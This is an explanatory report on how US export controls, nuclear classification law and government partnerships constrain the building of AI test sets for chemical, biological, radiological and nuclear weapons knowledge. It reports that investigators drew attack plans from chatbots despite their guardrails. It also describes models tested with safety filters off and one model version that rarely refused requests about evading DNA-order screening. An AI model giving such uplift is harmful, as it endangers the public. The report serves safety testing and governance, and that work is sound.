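# Export controls, classified information and government partnerships in building hazardous-knowledge test sets

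## What a hazardous-knowledge test set contains and which laws reach it

A hazardous-knowledge test set is a collection of questions and tasks that measures how much an AI model knows about making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, as do some independent organisations and government bodies. Building a test set is legally awkward because a good test of dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge, or come close to it, and United States law restricts who may hold it, share it or, for nuclear weapons, even write it down.

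### Who tests, and why

Models now know a great deal of practical biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, run by the nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% correctly with some safeguards switched off, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). There are also signs that people try to misuse such knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Two months later, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported that its investigators had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok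 despite the guardrails (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

The important measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other sources available to them. A dangerous answer alone doesn't show uplift, since an attacker also has search engines and libraries. Measuring it requires testing people as well as a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of this kind by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The participants had little scientific training (for biology, at least one college course but no finished degree), and each had to plan an attack. One group had only ordinary internet search. Another had the model from the start, and a crossover group drafted a plan without the model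 on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored each step for accuracy and completeness, and estimated its chance of success.

The study measures uplift in making a plan from scratch by comparing the model group with everyone who started without the model, and uplift in improving a plan by comparing the crossover group's two days. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings as high as expert instruction would, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND experiment, with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, that found no significant difference for biological attacks.

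A test set costs less than a study like that but is less precise. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that its multiple-choice questions cover information an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score does not show whether the model provides uplift.

Developers usually test their own models and then bring in outside evaluators. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) name firms such as Deloitte and Nemesys Insights, and government partners such as Britain's AI safety institute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

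In the United States, the government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, handles nuclear questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a June 2026 executive order also set up a classified assessment, led by the National Security Agency, that covers hacking ability but not weapons knowledge.

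### The parts of a test item

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a benchmark to a school exam because every model gets the same questions and the examiner marks the answers against criteria fixed in advance. A test item consists of one question or task, its reference answer and its grading rule. Running the item produces a model's answer and, later, a results report.

Here is an item with placeholders for its content. The question is what a technician should change after meeting Problem P at Step 4 while growing Organism X by Method M. The reference answer is Change C, for Reason R. Under the grading rule, the model earns one point for Change C and one for Reason R, but loses both if it also recommends Change D, a common mistake.

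The question may be harmless, and export law does not control it if textbooks describe Problem P. The reference answer is more likely to be a problem, because Change C could be an unpublished technique from a company laboratory for producing a pathogen on a control list. The grading rule can be just as sensitive, because it restates the answer and adds which mistakes matter. A results report that gives only an average score does not reveal Change C, but one that includes the model's full answers as an appendix is as sensitive as the worst of them. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same pattern in real evaluations, where prompts, testing protocols and reports can each fall under export control, and one round of tests might need several authorisations from two agencies.

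The model's answer is the hardest part to plan for, because nobody on the team wrote it. Suppose the answer recommends Change C and also includes a way to skip Step 5, which nobody asked for. The team now has know-how that was in neither the question nor the answer key. This does happen. In The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), David Relman, a microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its maker, recalled it "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

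Export law defines controlled information by what it would let someone do, so it makes no legal difference whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* sets out this argument. It also describes a trial in which the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to public models from four American developers, without trying to get round their safeguards. One expert in the military export rules judged that every model had produced information likely to count as controlled in at least one category. There was no official ruling, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right.

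A model trained on public text can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no one has ever published, and answering a single user does not publish it. When the Just Security article appeared, the export agencies had given no authoritative answer on how their rules treat such output. A team can therefore vet every question beforehand and still end up with a restricted document once the model responds. Uplift studies have a similar problem, since the participants' attack plans are new documents too.

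### From first draft to published score

Writing an item takes specialists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and still answer harmless ones. Fifteen experts with doctorate-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt then needed consensus approval across three rounds. During writing and review, an item is therefore seen by its writer and several other experts, and a careful organisation will also show it to a lawyer. Many of the best people for the job are not Americans, which matters for export control.

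While the set is in storage, only the people who maintain it and those who administer the computers holding it should have access. In its published principles, SecureBio describes keeping a holdout set of items that it shares with no outside body, and comparing a model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. A gap may mean that the other items have leaked. SecureBio also plants canary strings, distinctive bits of text that make a leaked copy easy to find.

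Running the test gives still more people access to hazardous information. The evaluator's engineers send the questions to the model, and an unreleased model normally runs on the developer's own computers, so the questions go there even if the evaluator keeps the answer key. SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests from the developers whose models it tests. It also asks for versions of the models without safety filters, to learn what a model could do if someone bypassed them. The evaluator's staff may then read answers that the public product would refuse to give.

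Software can grade multiple-choice items. Google ran each test 100 times with the answer choices shuffled, so that neither chance nor a model's tendency to pick a certain position would distort the score. Open-ended answers need human graders with expertise in the subject, who must see the reference answer, the grading rule and everything the model wrote. Other experts may take the test to provide a human baseline, but they often see only some of the items, as SecureBio notes of its own baselines.

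Reporting happens in stages, which followed one another quickly in the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It had found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety checks on DNA orders. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio sent the company its final report on 13 November, the model went on sale on 17 November, and the public summary followed on 2 December. Before publication, the developer may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unflattering results.

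The time from first access to final report was 18 days. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first export licence can take a month or more. A team that discovers halfway through that it needs one will therefore probably miss the release. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, asked the White House to have the export agencies issue general authorisations for safety testing in CBRN fields, or confirm that companies do not need them.

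### Four questions that sort the laws

Four questions sort most of the American rules that can touch a test item. Each leads to one main body of law.

| Question | Body of law | Who runs it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the information? | Classification | Department of Energy, for nuclear information | Decides what is Restricted Data, for the whole government |
| Who receives it? | Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Licenses transfers of civil and dual-use know-how under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) |
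| | | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), State Department | Authorises transfers of military know-how under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
| Where did it come from? | Possession rules for agents | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with the Department of Agriculture | Register the laboratories that may hold listed pathogens and toxins |
| What is it for? | Weapons offences | Department of Justice | Prosecutes people who make such weapons or help others to |

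Whether the United States government can classify privately written information depends first on its subject. Restricted Data is nuclear information that the law treats as classified from the moment it exists, and it can include a sentence that a private citizen types at home. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to decide such cases in writing and prohibit them from delegating the decision. In chemistry and biology, which have no equivalent category, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls.

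Under export controls, it can be lawful to show a file to one colleague but not to another, because releasing controlled know-how to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule does not cover U.S. citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

The possession rules cover the pathogen or toxin itself, so they don't apply to a team that only writes questions. They become relevant when an answer key relies on laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Bio-Probe, for example, asks a model to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have run but not yet shared publicly. Nothing suggests that those experiments involved listed agents. If a similar test used experiments that did, the laboratory would need to be registered and its staff vetted.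 The source of an answer also matters for export control, which exempts information that is already public.

The weapons offences are mainly concerned with purpose, and an honest evaluator's purpose is to prevent harm. But under the "catch-all" rules that CSET describes, the EAR have for more than 30 years barred transfers of otherwise uncontrolled items when the sender knows of certain weapons uses. They also forbid Americans to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think getting a model to describe such a weapon should not count as assisting, but they want BIS to say so explicitly.

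The four questions can be applied to the Organism X item. The item is privately written biology, so classification does not apply. If Change C is unpublished and a Canadian colleague grades the answers, the team needs to check export controls. If Change C came from work with a listed pathogen, the laboratory that did the work needed registration, but the evaluator who typed up the result did not. The criminal offences should not apply, because the team is testing a model and not helping anyone build a weapon.

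### Legal limits and voluntary withholding

Evaluators keep a good deal secret by choice rather than because the law requires it. Under its principles, SecureBio follows export law on the advice of counsel and separately withholds hazardous material on its own judgement, after checking it against BioTIER's list of things a model should refuse or consulting academics, civil society and governments. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which presents a public test set of stand-in questions, also reports that experts kept the most hazardous questions out of the release and that lawyers advised on export control. Contracts can also require secrecy. Relman would not say which chatbot he had tested because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker, but he asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name because he was afraid of inspiring an attack.

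*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is the nearest thing to a common standard for withholding information voluntarily. It suggests publishing the general method, the headline results and an example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. Detailed methods and full threat models would go only to trusted networks of researchers, developers and agencies. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would go only to the few who need them.

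An evaluator can revise a choice of this kind. The Forum suggests that information about a weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A legal prohibition, by contrast, lasts until the law changes or the responsible agency lifts it. Good intentions are also a poor defence, because civil liability for export violations is strict and the government need not prove fault.

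The two sets of limits also differ. The Forum defines its trusted networks by expertise and need, without mentioning nationality, so an evaluator could follow the tiers exactly and still make an unlicensed deemed export to a trusted British colleague. Evaluators also leave out much material that anyone may lawfully reprint. Published information is exempt from export control, but confidential test results generally are not, so an evaluator who keeps a dangerous answer key private for good reasons may also be leaving it subject to export rules.

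## Classified nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear items are the hardest for an outside evaluator to write, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make a private person's own work secret. Congress passed the first version of the Act in 1946. An early draft restricted only technical know-how and left basic science free, but nobody could find a workable line between the two, according to Arvin Quist's history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002). The final law controlled nearly all information about atomic energy. The 1954 Act kept that approach but made it easier to release information for civil nuclear power.

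### What counts as Restricted Data

Restricted Data is the Act's name for the information it protects. The definition is in section 2014(y) of title 42 of the U.S. Code, and the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page repeats it. It covers all data concerning any of three subjects:

- **"Design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons."** This means how a weapon works, how to build one and how armed forces would use it. Congress added the word "design" in 1954.
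- **"The production of special nuclear material."** Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, so this covers making the material that a bomb needs.
- **"The use of special nuclear material in the production of energy."** Read literally, this includes an ordinary nuclear power station.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. The Department of Energy (DOE) can declassify information if publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security", and the U.S. Code requires it to keep looking for more that it can release. This is why textbooks on reactor engineering are legal. Information about the military use of weapons can be removed by moving it to a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

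DOE's detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), usually called Part 1045. Officials presume that Restricted Data includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even for retired weapons, and details of the critical steps in making weapons material. They presume that unclassified information includes basic science, civilian power reactors (but not uranium enrichment), the generic effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how production processes work. These presumptions are only starting points, so a new detail in an open subject can still turn out to be classified.

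Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because no official has to classify it. Quist points out that a private person could create it and then not be allowed to keep it because they lack a security clearance.

Unlike Restricted Data, most secret government information becomes classified only when an official decides that it needs protection and marks it. Executive Order 13526 sets this process and does not cover private work. Many of these secrets are declassified automatically on a set date, but documents containing Restricted Data never are.

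The "born secret" rule has limits in practice. Part 1045 presumes that new information within the definition is classified until DOE's Director of Classification decides whether to classify it. The Director must consider, among other things, whether the information is already widely known and whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. When the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy classifies privately generated information, DOE must announce the decision in the Federal Register, but the notice need not give details. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the Secretary classified private work on SILEX, a laser method for separating isotopes.

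The statute and the regulation differ on when private information becomes classified. On a strict reading of the Act, a physicist's note about weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it. Under Part 1045, however, DOE "may classify" private information, which suggests that the note's status is not settled until the Secretary signs. Quist doubted that the Act gave officials so much discretion, since Congress had already classified everything within the definition of Restricted Data. An evaluator would be unwise to rely on the regulation's more lenient reading.

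### Offences and injunctions

The four criminal provisions that matter most to someone building a test set are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Receipt of Restricted Data*. They differ mainly in the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

| Section | Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone communicates Restricted Data to any person | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
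| 2274(b) | Anyone communicates Restricted Data to any person | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either of those ends | Ten years and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Anyone acquires Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 2277 | A current or former federal employee, service member, contractor or licensee, or an employee of a contractor or licensee, gives it to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

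Under these sections, a person risks liability by sharing information, not by writing it down. Sharing is hard to avoid in an evaluation because reviewers, graders and the model's developer all handle the items. An honest evaluator has no intent to injure the United States, so 2274(a) and 2275 would not apply. "Reason to believe" is a lower bar, and section 2277 is lower still because it does not require any expectation of harm. Section 2277 also covers anyone who conspires to receive the data, so an outside evaluator who persuades a weapons scientist to pass on a classified answer could also be liable.

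The U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* section allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a person who "is about to" violate the Atomic Energy Act.

Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, including people outside government. Anyone who wants to release a document that may contain such data must first have DOE review it. If the document is not for release, a "derivative classifier" must review it instead. Derivative classifiers are trained to apply DOE's existing classification guides and usually work for an agency or its contractor, so an independent evaluator is unlikely to have one.

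These procedures may change. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* put forward conditional expiry dates for many regulations, including Part 1045. E&E News' *DOE moves to sunset 'outdated' regulations* reported that the department could extend the dates by up to five years. *Zero-Based Regulating* was a fast-track rule, and the department promised to withdraw it and go through an ordinary rulemaking if it received significant objections. Even if Part 1045 expired, Restricted Data and the criminal offences would remain because they are in the statute.

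### The Progressive case

For decades, private parties complied when the government objected to their writing. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Quist found only one case in which the government took a private party to court for refusing to comply over Restricted Data.

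That party was *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's analysis of how the Act might apply to AI, he had interviewed scientists and DOE employees and pieced together an account of how the weapon works. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept the public out of an important debate.

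On 27 February 1979, the managing editor sent DOE a copy of the article and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Instead, DOE officials decided that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the defendants argued that any diligent person could find the facts in the disputed article in public sources. The government replied that some of the material had never been published, and that the danger lay in putting certain concepts together for the first time. Bethe, a government witness, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

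Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that were not in the public material he had seen, and he thought that even the public material was there partly because of Morland's skill in recognising what was relevant and asking the right questions. The article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work.

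American courts are very reluctant to block a publication in advance, which is called prior restraint. Warren justified the restraint on the magazine by reasoning that wrongly silencing it would seriously infringe its rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He also distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those papers were historical, and no specific statute prohibited their release.

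Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe the article would injure the United States or help a foreign country, even though the editor was "totally convinced" that it would benefit the United States. Zhang and Henderson read him as inferring this from the article's content, taking the "reason to believe" as given once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. On that reading, good motives would not protect an evaluator who wrote a dangerous answer key.

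Warren offered the two sides mediation. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that barred the magazine from disclosing the Restricted Data in the article but allowed it to print the rest. He held a closed hearing that June on a motion to lift the order, but it stayed in force. The magazine could not publish the material for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. After other newspapers printed the information, the government abandoned the case and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

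The case therefore ended before any higher court could decide whether the First Amendment allows the government to silence a private person who has combined public facts. Warren's ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that prior restraints like this one are presumptively unconstitutional and that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test. A private test set might be harder to suppress, because showing it to a few graders is a less immediate threat than selling a magazine to the public. But its creators could not argue, as *The Progressive* did, that the public needed to read it.

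### Classification by compilation

Part 1045 has a counterpart to Warren's point about Morland's skill, since it allows officials to classify a document even when every fact in it is unclassified. They can classify it by association if it connects public facts in a way that is not itself public, for example by stating that Fact 1 is the reason for Fact 2. They can also classify it by compilation if it brings together many unclassified pieces whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify secrecy.

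The logic is that much of the work in a weapons programme goes into finding out which ideas are wrong. Public literature mixes correct statements with mistakes and speculation. A document that picks out the correct statements saves its reader that work, even if it adds no new facts.

To make a good test set, evaluators choose questions about the steps that matter, try to cover all of them, and mark the right answer to each. A set of 300 individually harmless items might therefore be classified because together they list every obstacle to building Device W. Officials do not mark individual portions of a document that they classify by compilation, so the evaluator might not learn which items to remove.

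The same reasoning could apply to a model. Zhang and Henderson argue that a chatbot's answer might be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources, and that the weights of a freely downloadable model might be too, if users could extract the information from them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is sceptical of the whole concern, and contends in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter for nuclear secrets is moot if the model never had access to any. Morland's article is a counterexample to the legal half of her argument, since he had no access to classified documents either. Her practical point is harder to dismiss, because a model trained only on public material may well assemble it wrongly, and an outsider has no reliable way to tell.

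### The unverifiable answer key

Only people with access to Restricted Data could tell. DOE has two main clearances, Q and L. Q is the full clearance, while L is a limited one for less sensitive information that resulted from Congress's 1954 reforms. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information needed for the job.

The "no comment" rule in Part 1045 prohibits anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy or classification status of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. The rule exists because a secret that has leaked among many false claims is still partly protected until an expert confirms it. Denials would also reveal secrets, because if a weapons scientist corrected only the false claims, readers would soon be able to infer that the others were true.

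For the same reason, a leak does not automatically declassify the information, although DOE will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. Court cases can undermine the policy against confirming classified information. For example, Warren's published findings described Morland's article as more accurate and comprehensive than anything in the public literature, which is confirmation that a cleared scientist may not give.

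An uncleared author can therefore write a nuclear answer key, but the cleared experts who know whether it is right cannot check it for that author, or freely write or share one themselves. Even when the NNSA and Anthropic worked together on a filter for nuclear questions, they had to test it on artificial examples, partly because the NNSA needed to keep some information classified, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

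### Controls on unclassified nuclear information

An item that is not Restricted Data may still fall under one of two other sets of rules.

Between 1955 and 1978, the US government declassified a great deal of nuclear information to encourage civil nuclear power, and some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than the government had expected. In response, Congress let DOE restrict certain unclassified information about defence programmes in 1981, as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI). UCNI includes the design of nuclear facilities, their security measures, and weapons information that was once Restricted Data. DOE can restrict this information only if it reasonably expects that release would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft, diversion or sabotage.

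According to Quist, Part 1017 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, applies only to government information and excludes documents that are already widely available to the public. It should therefore pose little risk to an evaluator who works from library books, but it might cause problems for one who receives an internal facility manual from a contractor, even if the manual is unclassified.

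Part 810 covers unclassified technology and assistance that Americans provide, directly or indirectly, for producing special nuclear material outside the United States, including know-how about reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. DOE has given a general authorisation for many partner countries and less sensitive subjects. Other transfers need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. The rules exempt publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, and include their own deemed-export rule. An unpublished answer about running a reprocessing plant could therefore need authorisation before a foreign colleague grades it. Part 810 is separate from the export rules of the Commerce and State Departments, so clearing an item under one regime does not clear it under the others.

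### One item, two authors

In a test item about a weapon, with placeholders for all technical details, the question might be which part of Device W an engineer must change under Condition K. The reference answer is to change Component B by making Adjustment J. Under the grading rule, the model earns one point for the component and one for the adjustment, but loses both if it names Component C, a common mistake.

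Suppose first that the author is a university physicist with no clearance, who worked out the answer from published papers. The Act does not forbid her to write it. But the answer concerns the detailed design of a weapon, so it fits the definition of Restricted Data and falls in a subject that DOE presumes to be classified. She also does not know whether Component B is correct, and a former classmate at a weapons laboratory who does know must not tell her.

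She could ask DOE to review the item, and must do so if she plans to publish it, but the review will not validate her answer. If DOE objects, as it did to Morland's article, she learns that the item is sensitive but can no longer use it. If DOE does not object, the answer may be harmless or wrong. The review may also be slow, since DOE aims to answer even general questions about its classification rules within 60 days, far longer than SecureBio had to assess GPT-6.2 Astra.

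If she skips the review and sends the item to a model developer, she has communicated it to a company. Her purpose is to prevent harm, so intent to injure the United States would be hard to prove. It is less clear whether she had "reason to believe" that someone would use the item to injure the country, particularly if a court followed Warren. A small, secure evaluation gives her a better defence than Morland had, but no court has tested that defence.

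If the author is a weapons scientist at a national laboratory who knows the answer, he must protect the document from the first draft at the highest classification level its contents might have and mark it as a working paper. A derivative classifier must review it before it leaves his group or after 180 days, whichever comes first. If it contains Secret Restricted Data, only cleared people who need it for their work may see it, and the model must run on a system approved for classified information.

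He cannot hand the item to an outside evaluator. If he did, section 2277 would apply even though he meant no harm, and it would still apply after he retired. He cannot grade answers either. If the physicist sent him 20 model answers and asked him only to tick the correct ones, each tick would confirm a technical claim. He could rewrite the item to ask about the general physics behind Condition K, and DOE might approve that version for release. That version would be lawful and accurate, but a model could answer it without knowing anything about Component B.

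### Can a private nuclear test set be both valid and lawful?

These difficulties suggest an argument that a private nuclear test set cannot be both valid and lawful. A valid set must test for the knowledge a weapon-builder would need. That knowledge is Restricted Data, whoever writes it down, so sharing it with reviewers and developers is a crime. Even if sharing it were legal, no outsider could show that the answers are correct.

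Whether a valid test needs such knowledge depends on what the test is meant to measure. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) presents 100 questions about the nuclear field in general, written by hand by experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The best models of the time did poorly on them. The set is public and is a reasonable test of nuclear knowledge, but a high score would not show that a model could help design a weapon. For that narrower purpose, the argument that general questions are not enough is right.

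Some of the relevant knowledge is not Restricted Data. DOE has declassified a great deal, including some facts about weapons, and an official declassification also gives the evaluator a trustworthy source for the answer. But DOE released those facts because it judged the risk acceptable, so the answers that an outsider can verify are mostly the ones that matter least. Combining too many of them could also create a classified compilation.

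Sharing such an item is also not necessarily a crime. For people who have never worked for the government or its contractors, the offence requires intent or reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The only court to consider the question in a contested case ruled provisionally. An evaluator's lawyer could reasonably call the law uncertain, but few organisations would want to risk an injunction or a ten-year sentence to settle it.

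The point about verification is the strongest. Warren found that the public literature suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb but nowhere correctly described the type that the United States used. Physicists without clearances could check one another's reasoning, and their agreement would be some evidence that an answer was correct, but a panel working from that literature might have agreed on a wrong answer key. To do better, the panel would have needed someone with access to Restricted Data to check the key, and only the government can authorise that.

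## Nuclear evaluations run with United States government laboratories

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff with security clearances asked the questions and judged the answers, since they could verify answers that people without clearances could not. However, the people who know how the model performed are not free to publish the results.

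Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported the tests that November. The pilot programme had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had run in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings.

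### How a classified evaluation works

Public accounts of the Claude tests give few details, but together with the classification rules and the White House's later instructions, they show how such an evaluation has to run.

Evaluators usually send questions to a model on the developer's computers. Restricted Data cannot go there, so the developer has to give the government a copy of the model. Engineers install it on a computer system that the government has accredited to hold secrets up to a stated level. Anthropic prepared Claude for this through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs separate clouds for classified work.

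The developer also takes a risk, because the copy contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. In a national security memorandum on AI, the White House (2024) told the Department of Energy to prepare the technical and legal tools for moving models into its test facilities quickly and securely.

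Cleared staff then write the test items inside the secure system. The memorandum called for automated evaluations, which staff can rerun on each new model, and for human-led red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous answers out of the model and follow up on promising leads. It also called for tests of modified models where appropriate. Staff might fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to learn what an attacker could get from a stolen copy. If they trained it on Restricted Data, the altered copy could presumably never leave the secure system.

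The weapons scientist could not give the item about Device W to an outside evaluator, but he can use it as written inside the accredited system. If the model answers that the engineer should make Adjustment J to Component B, he gives the answer both points. He may discuss it with a cleared colleague who needs to know. The question, key, answer and marked score sheet all stay inside the system.

A derivative classifier has to review anything the testers want to send back to the developer. A transcript would reveal the secret, and so would a note that the model knows about Component B, because it would confirm that Component B matters. A statement that the model gave worrying answers about modifying weapons might pass review, and a statement that the testers found nothing to object to probably would. If the answers were worrying, the developer's engineers would have to fix the problem without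 learning which answers caused it.

Clearances for a few of the developer's employees would help only a little. A cleared engineer could read the transcript in a secure room but could not describe it to the colleagues who train the model.

### What the October 2024 memorandum ordered

The White House issued its memorandum six months after the Claude pilot began. The memorandum turned a single company's experiment into government policy and divided the testing of AI models among several agencies.

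| Risk | Who was responsible | Task, with the deadline counted from the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop rapid testing, classified and unclassified, within 120 days, and complete first evaluations within 180 |
| Hacking, in classified tests | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop rapid testing within 120 days |
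| Chemical and biological, in classified tests | Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, with the AI Safety Institute | Draw up a roadmap within 210 days; Energy to set up a pilot project within 270 |
| Hacking, chemical, biological and autonomous behaviour, in voluntary tests before release | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models within 180 days |

Testing by the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, did not cover nuclear risks, according to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington. However, other agencies had to send the Institute the results of their own safety tests within 30 days, as far as the protections for classified information allowed.

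The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. They required the NNSA's facilities to be able to run tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level, the Department of Energy had no more than 30 days to evaluate it. SecureBio had less time than that with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The department was also to send the President an annual report, which did not have to be public. It was to include a summary of the findings on every model, a judgement on whether the department's test methods were adequate, and a recommendation on any corrective action. The White House mentioned action to stop the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so officials evidently took seriously the possibility that a commercial model might produce such data.

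The memorandum was more tentative about chemical and biological weapons. The roadmap had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking a classified evaluation for the development of an offensive capability. A government laboratory that secretly tests how well an AI model can plan a biological attack could easily give that impression.

The earliest of these deadlines fell in late February 2025, a month after President Biden left office, and Axios had wondered whether the testing partnerships would survive the change. The nuclear work survived, at least at first. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, its request for the budget year that began in October 2025, included the goal of keeping experts who could carry out "timely evaluations" of frontier models' nuclear and radiological knowledge, in wording almost identical to the memorandum's. However, a budget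 request is a plan and doesn't show which models anyone tested.

### What other developers have arranged

Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best documented of these evaluations. In the system card, or safety report, for its 2024 model o1, OpenAI said it had tested the model on nuclear and radiological questions without using classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

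OpenAI has since put its models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists use them for their own research. This shows that a commercial model can run inside a weapons laboratory, but using a model as a research assistant does not measure what information the public could get from it.

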